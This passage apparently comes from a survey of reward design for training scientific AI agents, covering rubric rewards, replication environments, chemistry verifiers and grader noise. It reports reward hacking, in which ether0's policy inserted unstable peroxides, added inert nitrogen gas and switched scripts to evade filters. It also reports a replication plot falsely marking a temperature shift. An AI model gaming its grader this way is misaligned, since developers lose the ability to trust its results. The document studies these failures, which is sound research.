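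The model that writes such a rubric supplies much of its content. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and the entire reference answer is that it is more soluble in ethanol. One of the rubric's seven criteria requires the right solvent, and the other six cover matters that are not in the reference answer, such as the polarity of the two liquids. The question also asks about "immulcifiers", presumably a misspelling of emulsifiers. The model copied the word into an important criterion, so a response earns credit for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

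In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory generated questions and rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents held by the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information. A model first summarised each document's main contribution, concepts and style of reasoning. It then wrote questions about the document, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria, and added cues for the judge, such as expected terms. The questions had to make sense without the document, because the model being trained never sees it. The judge sees both the rubric and the relevant passage. An automatic filter removed badly formed items, such as those with a missing field or a negative weight, but it did not check whether the science was right.

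Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, extracted tasks and rubrics from published papers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick read each paper and identified up to three insights. For each insight, it wrote a research goal describing the situation the researchers had faced, a rubric of 15 features that a good plan would need, and a reference solution. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cut each rubric to 10 features and kept the best goal from each paper, along with its rubric and solution.

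One of the resulting goals is to design an automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Five of the ten criteria restate requirements from the goal, such as full automation and the ability to handle many tools. The other five come from the paper. One is a sensible rule for when to stop revising the documentation, but another requires the paper's own approach, a trial-and-error method that imitates how people learn to use tools. A researcher with a different but equally good idea would lose that point. Any rubric based on a single solution carries this risk, whether the solution is a paper or a reference answer.

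### Turning a rubric into a reward

GRPO needs one number per response. Gunjal and colleagues compare two ways of getting it. In explicit aggregation, a judge decides on each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. The weights are 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. A response earns the pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake.

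Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind, for a total weight of 2.9. A response that misses only the important criterion scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. A response that misses only the essential one scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. If the essential criterion is the correct conclusion and the important one is a step in the reasoning, a well-presented response with the wrong conclusion earns about two thirds of the full reward, only 0.10 less than a response that reaches the right conclusion but omits the step.

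The same thing can happen with real rubrics. In the bicarbonate question, the seven weights add up to 5.3. Suppose a response does the calculation correctly but then recommends giving all 780 mEq. It misses the three criteria on the safe dose, partial correction and the danger of overcorrection, whose weights add up to 2.6. If the judge accepts the other four, the response still scores 0.51, although its advice could harm the patient.

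Partial credit also clearly helps in training. Suppose the policy writes four responses to the question with the four-part rubric, and all of them reach the wrong conclusion. A verifier would give each one zero, and the question would contribute nothing to the update. With the rubric, a response that meets the other three criteria scores 0.66, one that also misses the optional criterion scores 0.55, one that only avoids the pitfall scores 0.31, and one that meets none of the criteria scores 0. GRPO converts these scores into advantages of about +1.09, +0.68, −0.27 and −1.50. These advantages give the policy a training signal, but they train it to write more responses like the best of the wrong ones. If the policy sometimes gets everything right, those responses earn the largest advantages, so the problem is worst on questions it almost never solves.

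Bhattarai and colleagues offer a statistical argument for having many criteria. If the judge makes independent random errors of variance τ² on each criterion, the variance of the error in the reward is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j w_j\big)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

M_eff is the effective number of criteria. It equals the actual number when the weights are equal, and is about 3.5 for the four weights above. Averaging over ten equally weighted criteria would cut the variance to a tenth. But the argument assumes that the errors are independent, and Bhattarai and colleagues' judge scores all the criteria in a single reply. If the judge misreads the response or favors its style, it may make the same error on several criteria, and averaging would not remove that error.

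In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric with the response and gives a single mark from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1:

$$r = f(x, \hat{y}, \{d_j\})$$

where x is the question, ŷ the response, d_j the criteria with their categories, and f the judge. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat a wrong conclusion as fatal however good the rest is. The cost is that the developer can no longer see how each criterion affected the mark.

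### Results from training on rubrics alone

Gunjal and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B separately on their medical and science questions. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The main baseline was a judge that marked responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation beat this baseline by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, in relative terms, and did better overall than explicit aggregation. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being accurate and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

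The HealthBench result is more convincing than the GPQA-Diamond result. GPQA-Diamond is so small that, even if the baseline had answered half of the questions correctly, a 7% relative gain would mean only about seven more correct answers. The developers also chose the science questions to match GPQA-Diamond's topics. Still, the test is multiple-choice, so the policy could not have improved just by learning to satisfy rubrics.

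A separate experiment compared sources of rubrics. The team set aside 1,000 HealthBench conversations for testing and trained policies on about 3,500 of the others, which already had rubrics written by physicians.

| Training signal | Score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, with no judge | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall mark, with the reference answer | 31.7% |
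| Model-written rubric, without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with the reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric written without the reference answer helped the judge about as much as seeing the reference answer did. A rubric based on the reference answer worked best, which suggests that breaking an answer into criteria is useful in itself. Model-written rubrics also did as well as the physicians'. The small lead in the table means little, because an apparently identical setup scored 37.2% in another of the team's comparisons. However, the test favours rubrics in general, since HealthBench itself uses them.

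The other comparisons on the same 1,000 conversations suggest that the number of criteria matters more than their exact weights. With only the essential criteria, the score fell from 37.2% to 34.9%. Removing the category labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

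Rubrics also seem to make cheaper judges usable. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge, the policy trained with it scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, however, the gain was only 0.1 points.

Bhattarai and colleagues report much larger gains from their government documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, sampling 32 responses to each question. On new questions from the same collection, the model's average reward rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. A version trained to imitate written answers reached 41.8%. But GPT-OSS-20B scored the responses in both training and testing, and the group had no human grades to check its scores against. The trained model may have partly learned to write whatever GPT-OSS-20B scores highly.

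Scores on outside tests, which don't depend on that judge, rose less. Accuracy went up from 25.2% to 33.9% on the full GPQA and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and scores on two mathematics tests rose by one to three points. The gain on the full GPQA is about 39 questions, too many for luck in answering to explain. But the starting scores are about what random guessing would give on questions with four options, so some of the improvement may come from following the answer format more reliably. The results also come from a single training run.

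### Adding a check on the final answer

Chen and colleagues tried to fix the problem of well-paid wrong conclusions. OpenAI's o3 wrote a rubric for each open-ended question in their million-question collection, called Dr. SCI, with 14.5 criteria on average. A small language model also compares the policy's final answer with the reference answer. The reward becomes

$$R = \frac{w_{\mathrm{ans}}\, c_{\mathrm{ans}} + \sum_j w_j c_j}{w_{\mathrm{ans}} + \sum_j w_j}$$

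where c_ans is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The other weights are the same as Gunjal and colleagues', but w_ans is 4.0. In the four-part example, a response with the wrong conclusion would fail both the essential criterion and the answer check, and its score would drop from 0.66 to 1.9/6.9, or 0.28.

The effect is weaker with a longer rubric. For a Dr. SCI question about archosaurs, the rubric has 14 criteria whose weights add up to 11.0, plus an answer check with a weight of 4.0. A response that fails only the answer check scores 11/15, or 0.73. If it also misses all four essential criteria, it scores 0.47. A weight of 4.0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a wrong answer gets a low score. Chen and colleagues mention a stricter option, in which a response generally scores above 0.5 only if its final answer is correct.

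To compare rewards, the team trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model from the same starting point. They tested each copy on GPQA-Diamond and on GPQA-General, a version they made by having GPT-4o rewrite the questions without answer options.

| Reward | Training questions | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA-General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Judge's right-or-wrong verdict | 100,000 open-ended | 42.7 | 9.8 |
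| Rubric alone | 100,000 open-ended | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Rubric and answer check | 100,000 open-ended | 50.8 | 23.6 |
| Rule-based check | 100,000 checkable | 52.4 | 20.8 |
| Rule-based check, plus rubric and answer check | 100,000 checkable and 53,000 open-ended | 54.2 | 24.9 |

Adding the answer check to the rubric improved results in both tests, most clearly on the open-ended one. The policy trained with the rubric alone learned to write very long responses that earned points on many criteria. Its rewards also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 1,000 responses, compared with 0.24 when the answer check was included. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, the update is no smaller when rewards are close together, but more of it comes from the judge's random errors.

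Checkable questions were still useful alongside rubrics. Training on checkable questions alone gave a higher score on GPQA-Diamond, but a lower one on GPQA-General, than training on open-ended questions scored with both the rubric and the answer check. Training on both kinds of questions gave the best score on both tests, but it also used 50% more questions. On tests this small, a difference of two points is about four questions, so the order of the top few rows could easily change in another run.

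Chen and colleagues' base model scored 36.7% on GPQA-Diamond and 5.6% on GPQA-General. Training it to imitate the worked solutions of larger models raised these scores to 59.2% and 26.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised them to 63.2% and 32.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from imitation, which involved no rubrics.

### Research plans and the verdict of human experts

All of these experiments used a model or an answer key to judge whether the policy had improved. Goel and colleagues also asked people to judge, and chose a task with no answer key. Their policy, Qwen3-30B, writes a plan for a given research goal.

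The grader is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It receives the ten criteria, the reference solution and seven general guidelines, which include giving specific details, justifying each step and keeping costs down. For each criterion, it finds the relevant part of the plan and lists any guidelines that part violates. The criterion counts as met only if the list is empty. The reward is the fraction of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or ignores the required format. In early experiments without a length limit, the plans became much longer.

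Both parts of the grading scheme mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that plans from a 4-billion-parameter model met 12.0% of the criteria before training and 29.7% after training with the full scheme. The figure was 20.9% when the grader had only the general guidelines and 19.8% when it had only the specific criteria. Training the model to imitate the reference solutions cut the figure to 3.4%, because the model copied their style and began to miss requirements stated in the goal.

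Twenty-five machine learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared plans from the original and trained versions of the 30-billion-parameter model. They assessed plans for 100 goals from recent conference papers, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons, with a margin of 5.3 points either way. Where all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for two. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok 4 Thinking, a much larger model, for 59.6% of goals.

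The experts also rated 84% of the rubric criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. This is good evidence that a model can extract sensible criteria from a paper. It doesn't show that the lists are complete, or that a plan that fails one of the criteria is bad.

The average mark rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 on a scale from 1 to 10. Experts thought the trained model's plans were more thorough and met the requirements better, but preferred the original model's plans for feasibility in almost two thirds of comparisons and for clarity in more than half. Training had made the plans more complicated. Keeping costs down was one of the seven guidelines, but the grader applied it poorly, and the marks it gave for efficiency rose during training while those given by Claude Sonnet 4 fell.

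Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on recent preprints from eight fields, including physics and quantitative biology, and report relative improvements of 12% to 22%. The model trained on medical papers also improved by 15% on machine learning goals, which suggests that it had learned something general about planning research. But these scores came from a panel of three language models, which agreed only weakly with the human experts on machine learning plans (Cohen's kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The panel may still be right on average over hundreds of plans, as long as it doesn't share the grader's biases.

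The experts also judged the plans only by reading them. In 73.4% of comparisons, they predicted that the trained model's plan would lead to better research outcomes, but nobody carried out the plans to check.

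## The case for grading research by running code, repeating studies and measuring outcomes

The only way to find out how well a research plan works is to carry it out, so developers who build environments have the model do the research. They argue that a final answer or an essay leaves out most of the work of research, such as preparing data, noticing that a method has failed, or choosing a smaller experiment when the full one costs too much. A grader given only the write-up can't reward a model for doing these things well.

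People who judge research by reading it can also be swayed by how it sounds. In an interview for Latent Space's *Automating Science*, Andrew White, co-founder of the AI-for-science research organisation FutureHouse, says that training on people's ratings of hypotheses didn't work. The raters paid attention to tone, specific facts and whether they could act on the idea, but not to how different the world would look if the hypothesis were true.

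A finished figure may not show how its data were produced. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had models repeat a study of how well software predicts the forces between atoms in new materials. Part of the study trains the software on low-temperature data and tests it on high-temperature data. One attempt by GPT-5.5 produced a plot with this temperature shift marked on the axis. A grader could find only by reading the code that both sets of data came from a generator with no temperature setting.

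### The parts of an environment

An environment gives the model a task statement that sets a goal and an output format but leaves the method open. It also supplies data and tools, usually inside a container, an isolated workspace with the necessary software installed. The model works there as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps. Time and computing power are limited to keep the cost down, so the agent has to decide which experiments are worth running. The environment withholds a target, such as a measured value or a published figure. When the agent stops, a scoring program or a judge examines its output and returns a reward.

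Often there is no single correct result, only better and worse ones. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore scores each analysis by a quantity physicists care about, such as how clearly it would reveal a new particle. A function that rises with this quantity, but ever more slowly, converts it to a reward between 0 and 1. A simple function with this shape is

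$$R = \frac{m}{m + m_0}$$

where m is the measured quantity and m₀ a reference value, perhaps from a published analysis. Matching the reference earns 0.5, doubling it earns 0.67 and quadrupling it earns 0.8. The policy gains something from every improvement, and a solution that nobody anticipated gets full credit for what it achieves. A submission that is missing, invalid or late scores zero. On six collider tasks, leading models came close to human performance where the methods are well established, and differed widely on harder, state-of-the-art problems.

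Other environments use a list of yes/no criteria fixed for each task. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) describes a test of complete research projects with 8 to 17 scored criteria per task. The criteria include whether the agent built the comparison methods, obtained the right data and ran a test of statistical significance. Human annotators checked that each criterion was necessary, clear and distinct from the others. Such a list shows whether the agent did the steps, but an agent could do all of them and still draw the wrong conclusion.

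### Repeating published studies

Replication is a convenient source of tasks because a paper states the goal and its figures show the expected result, but the paper omits many details that an agent must work out. Falck and colleagues at the company Inherent built Replica, a collection of 310 such tasks from 100 well-known papers. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, including structural biology, materials science and weather forecasting.

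To make a task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds a figure that reports results, and software deletes it from the paper. The researchers inspected every task by hand and dropped the bad ones. The agent receives the paper without the figure, internet access, one seventh of a high-end Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) and 60 minutes. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent often has to design a smaller experiment that stays as faithful to the original as possible.

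Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task. It doesn't see the missing figure, which keeps the criteria focused on the paper's claim and away from details such as the range of an axis. The rubric covers five things:

- how closely the new figure matches the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment really tests what the paper describes
- whether the agent made good use of its computing budget
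- whether it followed instructions and did not cheat

The judge, GPT-5.5 working as a coding agent, has ten minutes to examine the original figure, the new one, the code and the full record of the attempt, and it can rerun the code. It scores each of the five from 0 to 1, and the average is the reward.

This scoring has a weakness when the published result is wrong. Suppose an agent tests a claim carefully and finds that it doesn't hold. It might score 0.2 for the match, 0 for supporting the claim and 1 for everything else, which averages 0.64. An agent that just drew the expected curve might average 0.4, so the honest attempt would still score higher. But the highest score would go to an attempt that reproduced the false result by means the judge didn't detect, such as reporting only a favourable run. Falck and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing highly regarded papers. They acknowledge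 that a much larger collection would include results that don't replicate, and would need judges that can recognise them.

They used Replica to train Faraday, an agent based on the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6. Faraday decides what to investigate and can hand the programming to GPT-5.5, a far larger model. A single attempt includes many turns, some of them much more important than others, but standard GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same credit. The judge therefore also assigns each turn k a weight u_k. The software then rescales the weights to leave the total credit unchanged:

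$$\sum_k u_k n_k = \sum_k n_k$$

Here n_k is the turn's length in tokens (words or word fragments). For example, if an attempt has two turns of equal length, the weights might be 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the important turn three times the influence of the other while keeping the total the same. The team also averaged three verdicts from the judge to reduce noise. When they turned off the weights late in training, the average reward collapsed after about 50 updates.

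The judge scored Faraday above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Faraday's average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. The test results matter more because Faraday had practised repeatedly on the training tasks. They suggest that the agent learned something about replication that carries over to other fields. However, the same kind of judge supplied the rewards in training, so some of the lead may come from learning what that kind of judge scores highly.

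Two studies with human experts address this worry, but neither settles it. In the first, 19 experts ranked attempts at ten tasks. Their rankings agreed only weakly with the rubric judge's (average Kendall's τ of 0.19, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). But the experts also agreed poorly with one another (0.30), and the team had chosen the tasks because the rubric judge and a simpler judge disagreed on them. When the two judges ranked a pair of attempts in opposite orders, the experts sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which could be due to chance.

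In the second study, experts ranked Faraday's attempt above both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons. All 41 comparisons came from cases where the judge had put Faraday at least 0.2 points ahead. The study therefore shows that the judge's clearest verdicts are usually right, but not that experts would prefer Faraday's work in general.

The individual attempts give a better idea of what the training rewarded. One task was to repeat a study in which a program searches a mathematical space for promising molecules and converts points in that space back into chemical structures. Faraday built a model that could do this conversion. GPT-5.5, working alone, built one that couldn't, so every molecule in its figure came from the existing dataset. Researchers from four of the original studies also reviewed Faraday's replications. They praised parts of the work, but one thought Faraday had probably chosen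 too easy a problem, and another found needlessly convoluted code.

### Research tasks written by physicists

A replication task tells the agent which result to aim for. Physicists can instead write tasks from their own research and withhold a result they know how to check. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists wrote 56 tasks across nine areas of theoretical, computational and experimental physics. The agent must review the literature, plan and carry out the research, and submit structured results and a manuscript. Programs check the results, and rubrics written by experts cover the quality of the research. An attempt succeeds only if it passes every program's test and meets every criterion the experts marked as essential.

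In the first round, 22 models attempted each task three times in various configurations, and the best configuration met this standard in only 46 of its 168 attempts (27.4%). A manual review of the attempts found that the main weaknesses were loose reasoning and limited expert intuition, more than missing knowledge or errors in execution. A test that checked only facts or working code would have missed these problems with reasoning and intuition.

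BenchFlow, the company behind the test, also trains models on physicists' tasks. *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) introduces a model that the company trained with reinforcement learning, starting from GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model with 320 billion parameters. BenchFlow notes that developers routinely use programmatic tests as rewards for coding agents but rarely do so in science. It had finished all the original training tasks by the end of July 2026, before three of the five tests in the table came out.

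| Test | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash | Source of the GLM-5.3-Flash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics | 1.5% | 7.1% | Outside evaluator, rescaled |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 4.8% | 10.0% | Outside evaluator, different software and time limit |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general computer tasks) | 35.8% | 37.9% | Official leaderboard, reasoning effort set to none |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.6% | 56.1% | Outside evaluator |
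| GPQA-Diamond | 89.5% | 89.8% | BenchFlow's own run, same setup |

All five scores rose, but the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from training. Feynman-0 Flash had 24 hours per task on Terminal-Bench-Science, while the original model had eight. On FrontierPhysics, Feynman-0 Flash had three times the nominal limit, and its score amounts to solving four of 56 tasks. GPQA-Diamond is the only test in the table with the same setup for both models, and the gain on it is less than one question.

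BenchFlow has better evidence that the training helped outside physics, because it ran the original model on Terminal-Bench-Science in the same setup and compared results task by task. Feynman-0 Flash solved six tasks that the original failed, five of them outside physics. Six tasks are too few to show how large the benefit is. Much stronger general models also score well above Feynman-0 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.3% on FrontierPhysics, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 78.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science.

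### Literature research in a simulated web

Agents that answer questions by searching the literature need a different kind of environment. One attempt can take hundreds of searches, and commercial search services charge for each query and limit how many a customer can send. Developers have tried replacing the live web with a stored collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia, but agents trained this way often did worse than those trained with live search. Chen, Faria and colleagues argue in *DR Tulu 2* that the collection has to match the questions, and they build the two together.

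Their system starts with a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. A research agent explores the documents from each seed and gathers information that the policy won't be given. It uses this information to write a question and a verifier for the answer. Next, the system predicts which searches an agent will try, runs them once on the real web, and adds the pages to the stored collection. The policy can then follow a wrong lead and find plausible but unhelpful pages, as it would online. The team built one environment each for scientific literature, company filings and general web search.

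Chen, Faria and colleagues trained agents in the simulation and on the live web, then tested both groups on the live web. Average accuracy was 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training with live search and 38.2% after training in the simulation. They treat the last two results as equivalent. Using the simulation cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52, and the average time each attempt spent waiting for searches from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds. Agents trained in the simulation with a less capable search engine also performed better than those trained with a stronger one, apparently because they learned to keep searching.

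The resulting model has 4 billion parameters, but it averaged 49.3% on ten tests, close to the score of a model nearly a hundred times its size. It scored 39.0% on the Research part of FrontierScience, above the 38.3% that LLM Stats lists for Muse Spark. However, an agent with web search has an advantage over a model that answers from memory.

This is good evidence that a simulation can replace live search, which is easier to imitate than nature because a stored page has the same text as the original unless the original has since changed. The verifier is more limited because it depends on what another agent found in the documents. It may miss a better answer from elsewhere, and it can't show whether the papers are right.

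### Computed properties of molecules

In chemistry, a program can calculate some properties of a molecule directly. FutureHouse used such calculations to train ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in English and answers with a molecule or a reaction. It writes molecules in SMILES, which represents a structure as a line of text. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes 640,730 training problems and several kinds of verifier.

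| Task | Problems | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a molecule with a given formula | 18,738 | The right atoms, in a plausible structure |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | 115,977 | A change in solubility predicted by a model, within set constraints |
| Propose a one-step synthesis | 67,252 | Purchasable ingredients and the right product, as predicted by a model |
| Identify a molecule found in an organism | 74,164 | A structure sufficiently similar to the real one |
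| Choose a molecule by a measured property, such as scent or toxicity | About 16,000 | The correct option |

For most of the training, the reward was simply

$$r = r_{\mathrm{format}} \times r_{\mathrm{accuracy}}$$

where each factor is 1 or 0. The main exception was an early stage in which a molecule with the right formula earned 0.5 if it failed the other requirements. Many of the problems have more than one correct answer. The team's announcement, *ether0* (Narayanan, Braza and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a request for a molecule with the formula C₂₇H₃₇N₃O₄. The formula belongs to a real molecule, but the verifier accepts any plausible structure with those atoms.

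During training, the policy soon learned to produce molecules that satisfied the program's test of plausibility but would have been poor choices for a chemist. The team tried hand-written rules, machine learning models and a standard score for how much a molecule resembles a drug, and the policy got around them. To reach the required number of oxygen atoms, it inserted peroxides, which contain two oxygens bonded to each other and are often unstable. To raise the predicted solubility, it added hydrazines, which contain a similar pair of nitrogens and are often toxic.

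The team closed this gap by comparing each proposal with molecules that chemists had already made. They broke the known molecules into rings and small fragments, each fragment consisting of an atom and everything within two bonds of it. They then stored the pieces in a Bloom filter, a compact way of checking whether an item is on a long list. A proposed molecule passes only if all its rings and fragments are on the list. Narayanan and colleagues found this rule essential, even though it also rejects a sound molecule that contains a new kind of ring.

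Answers containing nitro groups passed the checks because these groups are common in real molecules, but chemists designing drugs prefer to avoid them. The team didn't want to mark these answers wrong, so it removed many of them from the data used to combine several specialist models into one. In the last 50 updates, it also gave a bonus reward for correct answers without nitro groups, peroxides, hydrazines and a few other unwanted features.

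White describes more loopholes in his interview with Latent Space. The policy began adding nitrogen gas to its reactions. The gas is easy to buy but took no part in the chemistry. The policy then proposed acid-base reactions that did little more than move a single atom. White responded by building a large catalogue of purchasable compounds. In the published version of the synthesis task, every ingredient must be in a catalogue, so the policy can't start from a near copy of the target unless someone sells it. A separate model, Molecular Transformer, must also predict that the ingredients produce the target.

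That last check is only approximate, because it relies on Molecular Transformer's predictions. On the team's test of predicting reaction products, Molecular Transformer was right 64.1% of the time, and ether0 overtook it, reaching 70%. The checker is probably more accurate on the synthesis task, whose targets are made with well-understood reactions, but some rewards must still have gone to reactions that would fail in the lab. The solubility task has a similar weakness, because it uses a model's prediction of solubility rather than a measurement.

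The finished model outscored general-purpose models, chemistry models and human experts on all the open-answer tasks, though for most of these the test used the same checks as the training, including their approximations. On the multiple-choice questions about measured properties, the model did no better than OpenAI's o1 (50.1% against 52.2%). Narayanan and colleagues suspect this is because those questions were fewer and easier to memorise.

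### Laboratory experiments as the verifier

A laboratory experiment would avoid these approximations because it tests the molecule itself, but it is also the hardest verifier to use. Fang, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a computer can check a mathematical construction at almost no cost, while each biomedical test is slow, costly and only partly informative. An agent that learned from such tests would get sparse, delayed and noisy feedback.

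In the final stage of ether0's training, the policy generated 3,072 responses for each of 434 updates, or about 1.3 million in all. A laboratory that could make and test 1,000 molecules a day, which would be extraordinarily fast, would need about three days for each update and more than three and a half years for the whole stage.

Noise is a particular problem for GRPO. If four molecules are equally soluble and their measurements differ only by experimental error, the method still treats the highest reading as a success and the lowest as a failure. Repeating each measurement would help but multiply the cost. A negative result can also have several causes. A synthesis may fail because the design is wrong or because a reagent was impure.

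Developers have mostly used existing measurements. The ether0 team used them to train its model on scent and toxicity, but the supply is limited. The team had only 336 questions about acidity and 23 about molecules that change shape in light. BenchFlow looked for large agents trained by reinforcement learning in science and found one, Periodic Neon, which is trained on its own laboratory data and has reported tests only on analysing X-ray diffraction. Laboratory data can supply questions and reference answers without a new experiment to grade each response, so this example doesn't show that experiments have served as the reward.

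Physical simulation is the obvious substitute, but White, who used to build such simulations, thinks chemists rely on it too much. He says researchers have to simulate water at 330 kelvin (about 57 °C) to make it behave as it does at room temperature. Real catalysts have impurities and irregular boundaries that are too complicated for the standard methods. A policy trained against a simulator would learn to do well in the simulation, including where it differs from reality. This objection applies less to the collider tasks, because physicists themselves use simulated data to design and compare their analyses.

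### Scale, cost and the final step

Environments are also few and expensive. Replica has only 242 training tasks, compared with a million questions in Dr. SCI, and Faraday would have trained on each task about 27 times over 659 updates, with eight attempts each time. Falck and colleagues estimate that three machine learning conferences could supply 36,000 new tasks a year, so their approach could scale, but it works best for research done entirely on a computer. FrontierPhysics needed 42 specialists to produce 56 tasks, and no automatic method can yet replace such specialists.

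At 80 attempts per update, Faraday's training involved about 53,000 attempts, one hundredth of the number in R1-Zero's. If every attempt had used its full time limit, they would have taken about 37,000 hours. In the later stages, the judge could also spend up to half an hour on each one. The short limits made this training practical, but they confine it to small experiments. In a trial with up to eight hours and eight GPUs, Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks, but with one attempt per task, this is weak evidence of how well its skills extend to full-sized research.

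Another objection is that many environments let the agent do research but grade only the last step. Replica's judge, however, reads the whole record, and FrontierPhysics applies rubrics as well as programs. Both therefore depend on someone's criteria for good research, as an essay rubric does, although the code and data make false claims easier to catch. A program that scores only the result does not depend on such criteria, but it also does not assess how the agent reached that result.

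In that case, the reasoning can deteriorate, as it did during ether0's training. As accuracy rose, the model's explanations began to include invented chemicals, nonsensical formatting and text in other alphabets. Before combining the specialist models, the team had a judge remove the worst examples, which improved the reasoning slightly and raised test scores by a few percentage points. The judge filtered out text with Arabic characters, but in the next stage of training the model started using Cyrillic ones. The team then added a program that screened for more than 20 scripts.

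## How much grader error can training tolerate?

Every grader described so far makes mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much those mistakes harm training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short Python programs while inverting the rewards for about one in five groups of responses. On new problems, it scored within one percentage point of the 89.0% achieved by training with correct rewards. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on mathematics problems with wrong reference answers. It ended up 8 to 10 percentage points less accurate than a model trained with correct answers.

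Both results can be right because the errors were of different kinds. The errors in Plesner and colleagues' study were random, whereas a wrong reference answer produces the same wrong verdict every time the question comes up. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the structure of grading errors matters more than their frequency, and that the worst errors are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

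### Random errors

Let r* be 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let r̃ be the reward the grader gives. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the chance that a wrong response earns a 1, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the chance that a correct response earns a 0. On average, a wrong response therefore earns ρ⁺ and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,r^*$$

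GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the factor J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, known in statistics as Youden's index. J is the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong responses, and it equals 1 for a perfect grader.

Suppose a grader accepts 20% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. The average reward is then 0.2 for wrong responses and 0.9 for correct ones, so J is 0.7. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the result a little. In the earlier photon example, where a quarter of the responses were correct, accurate grading gave advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. With the faulty grader, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The average advantages shrink to +1.08 and −0.36, and the gap between them falls by 37%.

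Training can still go in the right direction when most rewards go to wrong responses. Suppose a grader rewards 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, and the policy solves only 5% of the problems. Out of 1,000 responses, the grader rewards 45 of the 50 correct ones and 190 of the 950 wrong ones. About four fifths of the rewards go to wrong responses, but the updates still favour correct responses on average because each one is more likely to be rewarded.

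When J is 0, the grader accepts correct and wrong responses equally often, so its rewards carry no information about correctness. A grader that tosses a coin has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything. When J is below 0, the grader accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived how p, the probability of a wrong response, changes during training. In the simplest case,

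$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2$$

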